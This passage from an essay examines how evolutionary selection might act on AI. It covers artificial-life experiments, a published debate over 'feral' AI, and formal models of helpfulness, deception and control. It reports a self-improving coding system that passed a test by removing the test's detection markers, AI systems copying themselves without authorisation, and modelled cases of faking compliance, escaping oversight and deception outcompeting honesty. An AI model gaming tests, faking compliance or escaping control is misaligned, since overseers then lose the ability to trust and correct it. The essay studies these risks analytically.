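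Programs that resisted the parasites then spread. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) describes others, called hyper-parasites, that used the parasites' own method to copy themselves. When a parasite jumped into a hyper-parasite's code, that code made the parasite's processor copy the hyper-parasite. There were also cooperators, which ran partly their own code and partly an identical neighbour's, and both gained. Hamilton's rule suggests that identical neighbours should cooperate, but Ray reported that cheats exploited this cooperation by sitting between two cooperators and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

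Biologists would recognise all of these relationships, yet no program in Tierra could detect a rival or wish it harm. A parasite was a list of instructions that happened to leave more copies. Rivalry therefore needs neither intelligence nor a motive to dominate, provided that things copy themselves with variation and space is limited.

But rivalry did not lead to intelligence. From 1997 Ray ran a version of Tierra across a network of universities, hoping that more space and more interactions would keep evolution going. Even so, *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* concludes that Tierra's programs did not meet Ray's own definition of life, which requires open-ended evolution as well as self-copying.

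Avida, a later system, works in much the same way but gives programs extra processor time for carrying out computations chosen by the experimenters. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps to copy itself and receives 1,000 steps of processor time. If it spends another 300 steps on arithmetic, then in Tierra it makes 1,000/1,300, or 0.77, of a copy in that time. If Avida doubles its time for doing the arithmetic, it makes 2,000/1,300, or about 1.5 copies. Biologists have used Avida to study how complex features evolve. Its programs still copy themselves, but people decide which computations to reward, so it lies somewhere between Tierra and dog breeding.

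### Replicators that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida began with a replicator that a person had written. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues investigated whether one would appear by itself. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. A byte can have 256 values, and only ten of these were instructions in BFF, their main programming language. The instructions moved pointers, raised or lowered a byte by one, copied a byte, or marked the start or end of a loop.

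In each round the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into a single program of 128 bytes, ran it, and cut it in two again. Programs could rewrite themselves and their partners, so both halves generally came back changed. Nothing scored them, and their number never changed. If S is a replicator and F is the program it meets (its "food"), the simplest kind of replication is

S + F → 2S

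The soup never had any spare room, so each new copy destroyed another program. Lewontin's bacteria, by contrast, could multiply for a while without taking anything from one another.

Replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues planted one hand-written replicator, it took over that quickly 22% of the time, so replicators had seldom been present from the start in the other runs. Most lone replicators were evidently destroyed before they could spread, sometimes because a partner's code overwrote them. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and the team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and one another.

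Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, revised this conclusion. The original experiment had detected replicators by how far the soup could be compressed, which reveals them only after they have filled it with copies. Knierim and colleagues developed a test that could identify a single replicator. They then compared how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first one:

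| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful value made more common | 94,000 |

With the right raw materials, chance alone can therefore produce replicators faster than interaction between programs can. The researchers chose those materials knowing what a replicator needs, so the result doesn't show that replicators are common among programs in general. Replicators still need interaction to spread, because a program can't replace another one it never interacts with.

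In some languages, replicators may be too rare to appear. A variant of the language Forth produced them within 1,000 rounds in almost every run. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none had appeared after billions of executions, although when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues inserted one, it often took over. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long, and even a variant of the language that needed only 25 bytes produced none. A large AI model is billions of times longer, so it would not start copying itself through random changes to its bytes. Someone would have to build it to do so, or it would have to learn how.

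Competition between replicators sometimes fades. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged Forth programs on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbours, one replicator took over, then diverged into several kinds that continued to compete. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* describes another grid world without a goal, whose cells run small neural networks. In one long run, the cells filled the grid, after which few died and few new ones formed. With so few places falling vacant, competition faded and the population settled into "stable colonies of shared genotype".

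### The warning about evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026 by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, applies these lessons to current AI. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios like Tierra, in which selection arises without human direction. They think AI development is moving from the first towards the second.

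They think human-level intelligence is the wrong threshold to watch. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement on the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It adds that AI and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system would sooner or later divert what people need to survive. That follows only if nothing stops the system's growth the way food shortages and predators stop the growth of every existing species.

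A strong argument for Darwinian rivalry among self-copying programs is that imperfect control breeds resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. If 100 of a million such programs can evade a scanner that removes 99.9% of the others, the first sweep leaves about 1,000 ordinary programs and all 100 evaders, raising the evaders' share from 0.01% to 9%. If the population then grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second sweep leaves about 900 ordinary programs and 91,000 evaders, so 99% of the survivors are evaders. The programs don't have to understand the scanner, but some must happen to differ in a way that defeats it, and people must fail to improve it between sweeps.

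Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeding AI would remain as safe as breeding animals. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm, but people breed AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape. AI could also evolve faster than animals because it can pass on what it has learned. In an article carried by Stuff, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks suggests that a language model could work out which functions it needed to survive and copy itself, then find code that supplied them. He likens this shortcut to bacteria swapping genes.

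Szathmáry is known for his work with Maynard Smith on major transitions in evolution, some of which merged separate organisms into one. He warns of a transition in which AI replaces or at least dominates people instead of merging with them. To prevent this, he and his co-authors want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

### Domesticated or feral

Boudry, whose earlier paper with Friederich compared AI companies to dog breeders, replied in PNAS that AI was domesticated and not yet feral. He accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but disagrees about where AI falls. He argues this at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, named after the enchanted brooms that multiply in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.

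The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming problems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the problems, and that success on them largely determines which programs leave offspring. He is right about the source of the selection, but people can choose a test without foreseeing everything that will help a program pass it.

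Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody controls copying centrally. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all modify the model, and some may favour versions that hold people's attention or evade filters. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He thinks breeders with different tastes are more likely to produce a variety of AI types than one selfish type. When a criminal breeds a program for attack, Boudry attributes the harm to the criminal's intentions, much as he attributes cigarettes to tobacco companies' pursuit of profit. This is a reasonable account of where the program's harmful traits come from. It is less reassuring about what would happen if the criminal lost control, because a program bred to resist removal would already have that advantage when it began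 spreading on its own.

Boudry expects that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. He doesn't think this would end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus programs have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He admits that people drove several large animal species to extinction, but says that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI as well as with people. But a parasite can kill many hosts without exterminating them, so these comparisons are better evidence against extinction than against disaster.

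A reader of Boudry's essay suggested another reason for hope. Feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. An escaped AI would likewise start with the traits its developers had trained into it. How long those traits lasted would depend on how faithfully the AI copied itself and whether docile copies were easier to catch.

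### The rejoinder

In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports them. If a system fails with probability p each time it is used, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3 in 10,000, the system has about a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests. A system that passes them all might therefore still fail about 3,000 times in ten million uses. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the tests resemble real use.

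Boudry answered, as he and Friederich had before, that dog breeders succeeded without understanding genes. But a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy, while dogs differ slightly from one another, so one dog biting doesn't mean the others will.

Müller and his co-authors also worry that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people, and use that leverage to gain the ability to copy themselves with variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits its genes by misleading birds, but he says that whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copying. This claim is too strong, because owners may choose to copy a sales program that makes money by misleading customers, which gives deception the feedback that Boudry says is missing.

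Müller and colleagues point out that current AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without authorisation. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability but think it makes a shift to uncontrolled selection possible. However, a system that makes only exact copies of itself does not yet meet Lewontin's conditions, because selection would have no differences to act on.

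Part of the dispute over timing concerned the first paper's suggestion that AI might have a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for an immense time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and his co-authors replied that they had instead meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated those routes more strictly in advance.

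They want regulators to apply the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry distrusts the principle because forgoing a technology can also kill people. He notes that when several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, COVID-19 was causing far more clots than the vaccine. He allows that truly catastrophic risks may deserve an exception.

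Both sides regard uncontrolled selection as dangerous and think it could produce selfish systems well before AI matches human intelligence. Both would ban the release of self-copying agents. They disagree about how near such selection is, how much damage it would do, and whether people can keep breeding cleverer systems without making them harder to control.

### When selection for one trait changes another

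On this last disagreement, Boudry cites chess programs, which have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can't plan around their operators, so they are weak evidence about systems that can. The answer depends on whether ability and controllability are linked, so that selection for one also changes the other.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how such a link can work, using accuracy and cost. They had populations of twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt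 was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for each token, or word fragment, an agent produced. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent in the second market would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. At 160 tokens, it would lose 60 units a round and go bankrupt in the seventeenth.

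After 25 rounds, average accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, average use fell from 309 tokens to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nothing in the rules rewarded wrong answers. Models do better at arithmetic when they write out their working, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" suppressed it. The rewording alone did not cause the drop, since accuracy rose from 38% to 67% in a third set of populations where the experimenters replaced agents at random, though this rise was not statistically significant.

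The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so none could have been scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes. The comparison is a little unfair, because few customers would keep paying for sums that were wrong nine times out of ten. It fits better for work that nobody checks. The experiment supports the general worry that breeding for one trait can produce another, but the researchers chose a link between traits that they already knew about. Nobody has shown that selecting AI for greater ability weakens human control in the same way.

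### Measuring how evolvable a system is

If the sides disagree about how near uncontrolled selection is, a way to measure that would help. Rana and Singh (2026) proposed one in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in PNAS a week after the rejoinder. They want developers to assess the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools, for five properties. The table applies these to the original Tierra and to the arithmetic markets.

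| Property | Tierra | Arithmetic markets |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | Yes | No; the experimenters' software makes the copies |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, in its code | Yes, in system prompts |
| Produces variants | Yes, through random errors | Yes, by rewording prompts |
| Faces selection | Yes, for memory and processor time | Yes, through bankruptcy |
| Can act on the outside world | No | Only by submitting answers |

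Tierra has four of the five properties and is harmless because it lacks the fifth, so counting them would be a poor way to measure danger. An AI agent with internet access, a stolen credit card and the ability to rent computers might be much more worrying than Tierra, even if it had copied itself only once so far.

Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools and merged models each version came from. They would also allow release only under explicit limits. An agent could not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision, and each variant would carry a signature that its developers could revoke. Developers would have to run the agent in isolation, have someone independent log its riskier actions, and show that it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

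Most of these limits are prohibitions rather than measured thresholds. Rana and Singh do not say how much variation is too much or how many generations are too many, and an inspector would need those figures to settle the argument over the Darwin Gödel Machine. Lineage records could at least show whether docility was declining from one version to the next while developers could still act on it. They would do little to stop someone who deliberately released a self-copying agent and kept no records.

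## What mathematical models of AI evolution predict

Cowen asked for a model of AI evolution to replace Hendrycks's verbal argument, and in 2026 researchers published several. Four of them assign numbers to quantities that the dispute over dogs and feral programs left vague, such as how many copies a system gives up by being helpful and how often a tester mistakes a bad system for a good one. The researchers invented these numbers, and nobody has fitted any of the four models to records of real AI lineages, so each model can show only what follows from its assumptions.

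### Helping people as a form of insurance

In an 1863 essay, Samuel Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that dependence is not enough to ensure kind treatment. Suppose one AI lineage spends part of its income on public health, and healthier people buy more AI. Every lineage gains from the larger market, but the helpful one bears the whole cost, so it falls behind unless people favour it over the others.

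Lo and Zhao's model counts AI "instances", each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting a few months to a year. An instance can spend everything it earns on making more copies, which they call self-directed behaviour, or spend a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, which they call aligned behaviour regardless of the motive.

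Occasionally a shock hits a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in the shared weights, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. After a shock, instances leave copies only if someone restores them, and people may prefer to restore those that have helped.

In the simplest case, people restore every helpful instance and no self-directed one, the lineage cannot restore itself, and people give no other rewards. Let f be the share of the lineage's instances that help, and p the chance of a shock in any generation. In a normal generation a self-directed instance leaves m copies and a helpful one leaves m(1 − c), so the lineage multiplies by m(1 − cf). After a shock only the helpful instances leave copies, h each, so the lineage multiplies by hf. Growth compounds over generations, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

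G(f) = p log(hf) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

The slope is zero where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which puts the maximum at f = p/c. If p is greater than c, the maximum is at f = 1.

If shocks come once in fifty generations (p = 0.02) and helping costs a tenth of an instance's income (c = 0.10), selection favours a lineage in which one instance in five helps. A lineage that never helps dies at the first shock, while one that always helps survives every shock but gives up a tenth of its growth in every other generation. Over fifty generations, the mixed lineage would typically grow about thirteen times as large as the one that always helps.

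This requires the instances to act independently, so that some of them are helping whenever a shock arrives. Copies of one model may well behave alike. With the same numbers, a lineage whose instances all did the same thing in each generation would do best by always helping if it could not restore itself at all, and by never helping once its ability to restore itself passed about 0.6% of what people could do for it. Partial helpfulness in Lo and Zhao's model therefore depends on instances acting differently from one another, which makes their result for a large fleet of agents that share one set of weights less secure.

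### Two ways for the incentive to disappear

People make mistakes about who has helped them. Let s be the chance that people restore a helpful instance, and 1 − s the chance that they restore a self-directed one. At s = 1 they are always right, and at s = 1/2 they might as well toss a coin. The difference between the two chances is r = 2s − 1. Let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for an instance they choose to restore. The selected share of helpful behaviour is then

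f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

or zero if this is negative. The second term is there because self-directed instances get some restoration without paying for it, and the third because a lineage that can repair itself has less need of people. The table works the formula for p = 0.02 and c = 0.10.

| How often people choose correctly (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of people's | At 20% |
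|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% help | 10.2% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours any help only if both conditions meet their thresholds. People must choose correctly at least about 85.5% of the time, even if the lineage depends on them completely. The lineage must also be less than about a fifth as able as people to restore itself, even if people never make a mistake.

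A lineage could cross the second threshold by investing in its own repairs. In this example, with perfect targeting, one unit of income spent on helping restores ten units after a shock. If the same unit spent on backup systems restored eleven, selection would favour backup systems and helping would stop abruptly.

A lineage could also cross the threshold by growing. Suppose people can do a fixed amount of restoring in total, and the lineage can do 3% as much for each instance as they can. If the AI population grows tenfold, people can do only a tenth as much for each instance, so the lineage's own ability rises to 30% of theirs without any new technology. This argument applies to repairs that take labour or hardware for every copy, but not to software patches, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

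Both thresholds apply when people reward helpfulness only after a shock. If people also reward it in normal times, and the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favours lineages in which every instance helps. The condition is rB ≥ c, where B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal number of copies, r measures how accurately people target the reward, and c is the cost of helping. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting accuracy in place of relatedness. If people choose correctly 90% of the time and helping costs a tenth of income, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

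Cowen's customers, who do not want ruthless assistants, provide this kind of reward. When Hendrycks expects ruthlessness to win, he is in effect assuming that the reward is too small, or goes to the wrong systems too often, to make up for what honest systems give up.

### Who pays for careful choosing

Lo and Zhao model careful people, who make an effort to judge which AI systems are helpful, and indiscriminate people, who restore systems at random. Helpful AI can be what economists call a public good, which benefits even people who made no effort to get it. If everyone benefits equally, the careful people are always worse off by the effort they spend, and their numbers dwindle.

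If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, being careful can leave them better off, but only when enough others are careful too. With no self-restoration and the same p and c, at least 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any help at all, even if careful people never made mistakes. Care brings no benefit below that level and dies out, but above it more care brings more help, which can make the benefit of being careful outweigh its disadvantages.

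The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, so its decline takes human generations. This is hard to take literally, because companies and governments need much less time to decide how thoroughly to test AI, and they can make others share the cost, as regulators do when they certify aircraft. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. A company that investigates its AI supplier thoroughly pays the whole cost, while its competitors can wait for the findings.

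### Why some help may not be enough

Selection may favour some helpfulness and still favour too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, each helpful instance raises human population growth and each self-directed one lowers it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence can grow without limit, humans eventually depend on the balance between the two. They keep growing only if

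f > harm/(benefit + harm)

where "harm" is the damage from one self-directed instance and "benefit" is the good done by one helpful instance.

In the table's case where people always choose correctly and lineages can restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, selection favours help from 10.2% of instances. That would sustain people only if a helpful instance did nearly nine times as much good as a self-directed one did harm. Otherwise, if the AI population can outgrow people without human help, the human population falls towards zero even though 10.2% of instances are still helpful.

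An AI population that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive people extinct. As people decline, they restore fewer AI systems, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply and people recover. Butler's guess therefore holds in a weaker form, in which complete dependence prevents human extinction even if it does not make the machines kind.

Between these cases, the outcome depends partly on luck. In one set of simulations, people's ability to restore AI grew with their numbers, so helpfulness was more worthwhile when there were more people. From identical starting points, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. One run that ended well for people had five shocks in the first human generation, while one that ended badly had a single shock, and the AI population grew too fast for helpfulness to catch up.

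The gloomier results depend on the assumption that every self-directed instance harms people. But Lo and Zhao also say that instances get the resources to copy themselves through revenue and attention, and people who pay for a system usually benefit from it. A translation program that spends all its income on more copies of itself would count as self-directed, even though its customers are glad to have it. The assumption is more plausible where the people harmed are not the ones paying, or where systems no longer need customers.

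### Why harsher punishment can backfire

People can also restrict the copying of systems that misbehave, as dog breeders do with dogs. In this part of the model, Lo and Zhao leave out shocks and assume that testers misjudge one system in ten. A system can be openly self-directed, genuinely comply, fake compliance, or escape and copy itself outside official channels. Genuine compliance reduces its number of copies by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping by 20%. The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, where 1 is the number a self-directed system would leave if nobody restricted it.

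| Share of copies a failed system loses | Openly self-directed | Complies | Fakes | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, a system loses less by accepting the penalty than by avoiding it. Above it, the penalty also falls heavily on compliant systems, because testers wrongly fail a tenth of them, while systems that fake compliance have accepted a loss in exchange for protection.

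The upper limit exists because the testers make mistakes. If they misjudged one system in twenty instead of one in ten, compliance would beat faking even at the harshest penalty. The model also assumes that fakers never get caught, and a test that caught some of them would make faking less attractive. So the example supports accurate tests more than it supports lenient penalties.

When people lose control of copying, whether a trait they trained into AI systems lasts depends on how it affects the systems' rate of copying. If helping lowers that rate by 5% per generation, shocks are rare and people no longer distinguish between systems, the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8% of its starting value after fifty AI generations, or roughly twenty-five years, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.077.

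### How fast a population adapts

In the models described so far, each lineage behaves in a fixed way and only its numbers change. But AI systems can learn, and some now rewrite their own code. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares how quickly populations adjust with and without these abilities.

Here each individual chooses between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everybody who chose it and leaves m offspring, while the other leaves none. The first action succeeds with probability p, and a share f of the lineage chooses it. The lineage therefore multiplies by mf with probability p and by m(1 − f) otherwise, and its average log growth is

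log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If the first action succeeds 80% of the time, the lineage does best when 80% of its members choose it. An individual trying to maximise its own expected offspring would always choose the first action, but a lineage of such individuals would die out the first time the second action succeeded.

Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving otherwise its growth regret:

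p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. For p = 0.8 and f = 0.5 it is

0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

in natural logarithms. The lineage with f = 0.5 grows about 18% less per generation, and after ten generations the best lineage would typically be about seven times as large. The exact match with information theory depends on the losing action's leaving no offspring at all.

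Lo and Zhao then suppose that the world changes and the best value of f moves from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Under Darwinian evolution, nobody changes behaviour, so this rare type has to outgrow everyone else. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, a system first produces variants of itself, keeps the best, and then learns in the same way. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half.

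| How the population adapts | Generations until 99% of the lost growth is recovered |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the right behaviour starts out rare. The better type's log growth per generation is only 0.081 higher, so it needs about 114 generations to become as common as the other type. Learning avoids this delay and works even if no individual has the right behaviour at first.

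Part of the ranking follows from the model's assumption that learning and every variant always move a system in the right direction, which means that adding search to learning can only help. Learning beats selection alone in the long run only if a system learns more than about 7.8% of the remaining difference in each generation. At 5%, natural selection would eventually close that difference faster.

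### Getting to the wrong place sooner

A system that improves itself needs some measure of improvement, and that measure may be wrong. Suppose a lineage starts at f = 0.7, the best value is 0.8, and the evaluator rewards systems for being close to 0.5. The lineage's scores rise in every generation, but its growth regret also rises, from 0.03 to 0.19, and stays there. Producing more variants doesn't correct the evaluator's target and only brings the lineage to 0.5 sooner.

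The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding system that Boudry and Müller's team argued over, has already produced a case of this. Lo and Zhao recount that one of its descendants got a perfect score on a test of whether it falsely claimed to have used tools, by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims.

In this model, natural selection eventually corrects for the evaluator's error. If one individual in 10,000 still behaves optimally, its descendants' log growth per generation exceeds the misdirected lineage's by 0.19, and they typically equal that lineage in number after about 48 generations. A smaller error reduces growth less but lasts much longer. If the evaluator rewarded 0.78 instead of 0.8, catching up would take about 7,700 generations.

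But "right" in this model means whatever leaves the most copies. Selection corrects the evaluator because the evaluator's task is to predict reproductive success. If its task were instead to identify honest systems, and dishonest ones sold better, selection would undo its choices.

### Systems that design their successors

When a system designs its successor, the change can be far larger than a mutation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this process as an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Each program proposes successors with certain probabilities, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power its descendants get. People control selection by setting that amount, but they cannot choose which successors a program proposes.

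A theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher implies that if offspring are exact copies, average fitness never falls. Each generation, it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if two equally common types leave one copy and three copies, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5. Fisher's theorem is a special case of the Price equation, in which the term for changes between parent and copy is zero. In AI, that term may be larger than the term for selection.

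Fitness can fall in Harris's model. If each program proposes a single successor, and every successor is a little worse than its parent, the population gets steadily worse however well people choose, because they can reward only the successors that the programs propose.

A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, A's line is twice its original size and B's is about 38 times its original size. A company that kept only the best current performer would have discarded B, even though B was better at designing successors.

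Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level any program can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only copies of itself. The second condition, which Harris calls η-locking, ensures that a good design is never lost. If locked copies with a fitness of 2 make up 1% of a population and nothing else exceeds 1.5, they become the majority within 16 generations.

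Developers can already do something similar to locking a copy by keeping old weights on file. However, a locked copy in the mathematical model keeps its fitness forever, whereas a real AI system loses customers as their needs change, even if its file is intact. Under the weaker condition that every program has some chance of a successor at least as fit as itself, average fitness can rise and fall indefinitely.

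High fitness also does not guarantee safety. The theorem allows a shrinking minority of bad programs, and if one of them could cause a catastrophe, the population would be unsafe even if nearly all the others were excellent.

Harris's result on deception follows from the theorem. Suppose a program's fitness is the computing power it gains through real capability plus what it gains by deceiving its evaluators. If capability can bring at most 10 units and deception at most 3, the population's fitness approaches 13, which requires the maximum from both. Starting from equal numbers, the descendants of a capable deceiver with fitness 13 would outnumber those of an equally capable honest program with fitness 10 by 190 to one after twenty generations.

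This result depends on the assumption in Harris's model that capability and deception evolve separately, so a program can gain one without losing any of the other. If a program had to divide a fixed effort between them, and effort put into capability added twice as much to its fitness, selection would favour capability alone. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. A sales program that becomes better at understanding customers may also become better at misleading them, in which case capability and deception would rise together.

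Harris suggests that people choose which systems to copy using objective measures, such as performance on a computational task, instead of their own impressions. He accepts that systems might still exploit flaws in the task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the altered markers led an automatic test to give a false result, even though no person was judging it. Many things people want from AI, such as honest advice about a difficult decision, are also hard to score without somebody's judgement.

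### A simulation of tests that reward the wrong beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) describes the remaining model, a computer simulation that treats each AI model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how well it makes the model score on a test, and a true value to the world. A belief that scores well but does harm counts as deceptive, whether or not there is any intent to deceive. Models with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation.

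In Eicher's simplest simulations, run fifty times for each setting, a quarter of beliefs started out deceptive when signal and value were unrelated, and selection raised that share to 34.7%. When signal and value matched perfectly, the share was zero. Stronger selection changed the final share very little because models inherited beliefs but never gained new ones, so selection could only redistribute the beliefs present at the start.

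In a more realistic version, Eicher drew the beliefs from three overlapping groups: broadly benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied only 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes beliefs from the benign and neutral groups that also score well and do harm. When the deceptive group supplied 30%, the average true value of the population fell to about zero.

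Letting beliefs mutate made models much better at the test. At the strongest level of selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the true value did not rise with it.

Eicher then compared several remedies with an unchanged baseline. Tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by themselves, and average true value fell by 0.060. Evaluators who gradually became better at telling value from signal reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell by 0.101. Eicher calls this economically destructive, since a company that depends on high scores would have reason to keep the worse evaluator. Combining both remedies with mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while scores stayed about the same.

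Eicher concludes that no single remedy is enough. He also says that combining them improved all three measures, although the score did not improve. The evidence that all the remedies are needed is weak, because he did not test them in pairs. Better evaluators and mutation might have done as well without the adaptive tests. The simulation also made the evaluators improve, so it does not show how anyone would improve them in real systems.

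### Where the models disagree

All four models produce changes in behaviour without assuming that any system wants power or survival. They differ in whether selection corrects people's mistakes or exploits them. Selection corrects mistakes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, where copying depends on how well a behaviour works in the world, but exploits them in Harris's and Eicher's models, where copying depends on what evaluators believe. Real markets combine both. Customers may drop a coding program that fakes its test results, but a political campaign has less reason to drop a program that misleads voters.

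The models also imply different remedies. Harris would reduce the role of human judgement in deciding which systems to copy, while *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* requires people to keep judging systems, and to judge them well. Automatic measures could satisfy both if they tracked real benefits to people and were hard to game. Where no such measure exists, following Harris's advice would mean rewarding systems for something other than those benefits.

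The kind of selection Lo and Zhao describe may also be too slow to matter. In their simulations of AI populations after people give up control, the populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the behaviour that selection favoured. At two generations a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years. Developers would retrain their systems many times in that period, and systems that rewrite themselves could change even faster. Whatever sets the direction of those changes would then matter more than slow shifts in the number of copies of each system.

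Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts", but researchers could measure some of the quantities in them. A laboratory could estimate how often its testers go wrong by giving them systems it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Companies could work out how much revenue they lose by keeping a sales program honest. Researchers could combine lineage records of the sort Rana and Singh propose with figures for how widely each version runs, to find out whether honest versions leave more copies or fewer. The chance of a failure that disables a whole lineage would be much harder to estimate, and in Lo and Zhao's simplest case the predicted share of helpful systems is proportional to that chance.

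## Arguments from entropy, self-maintenance and common origin

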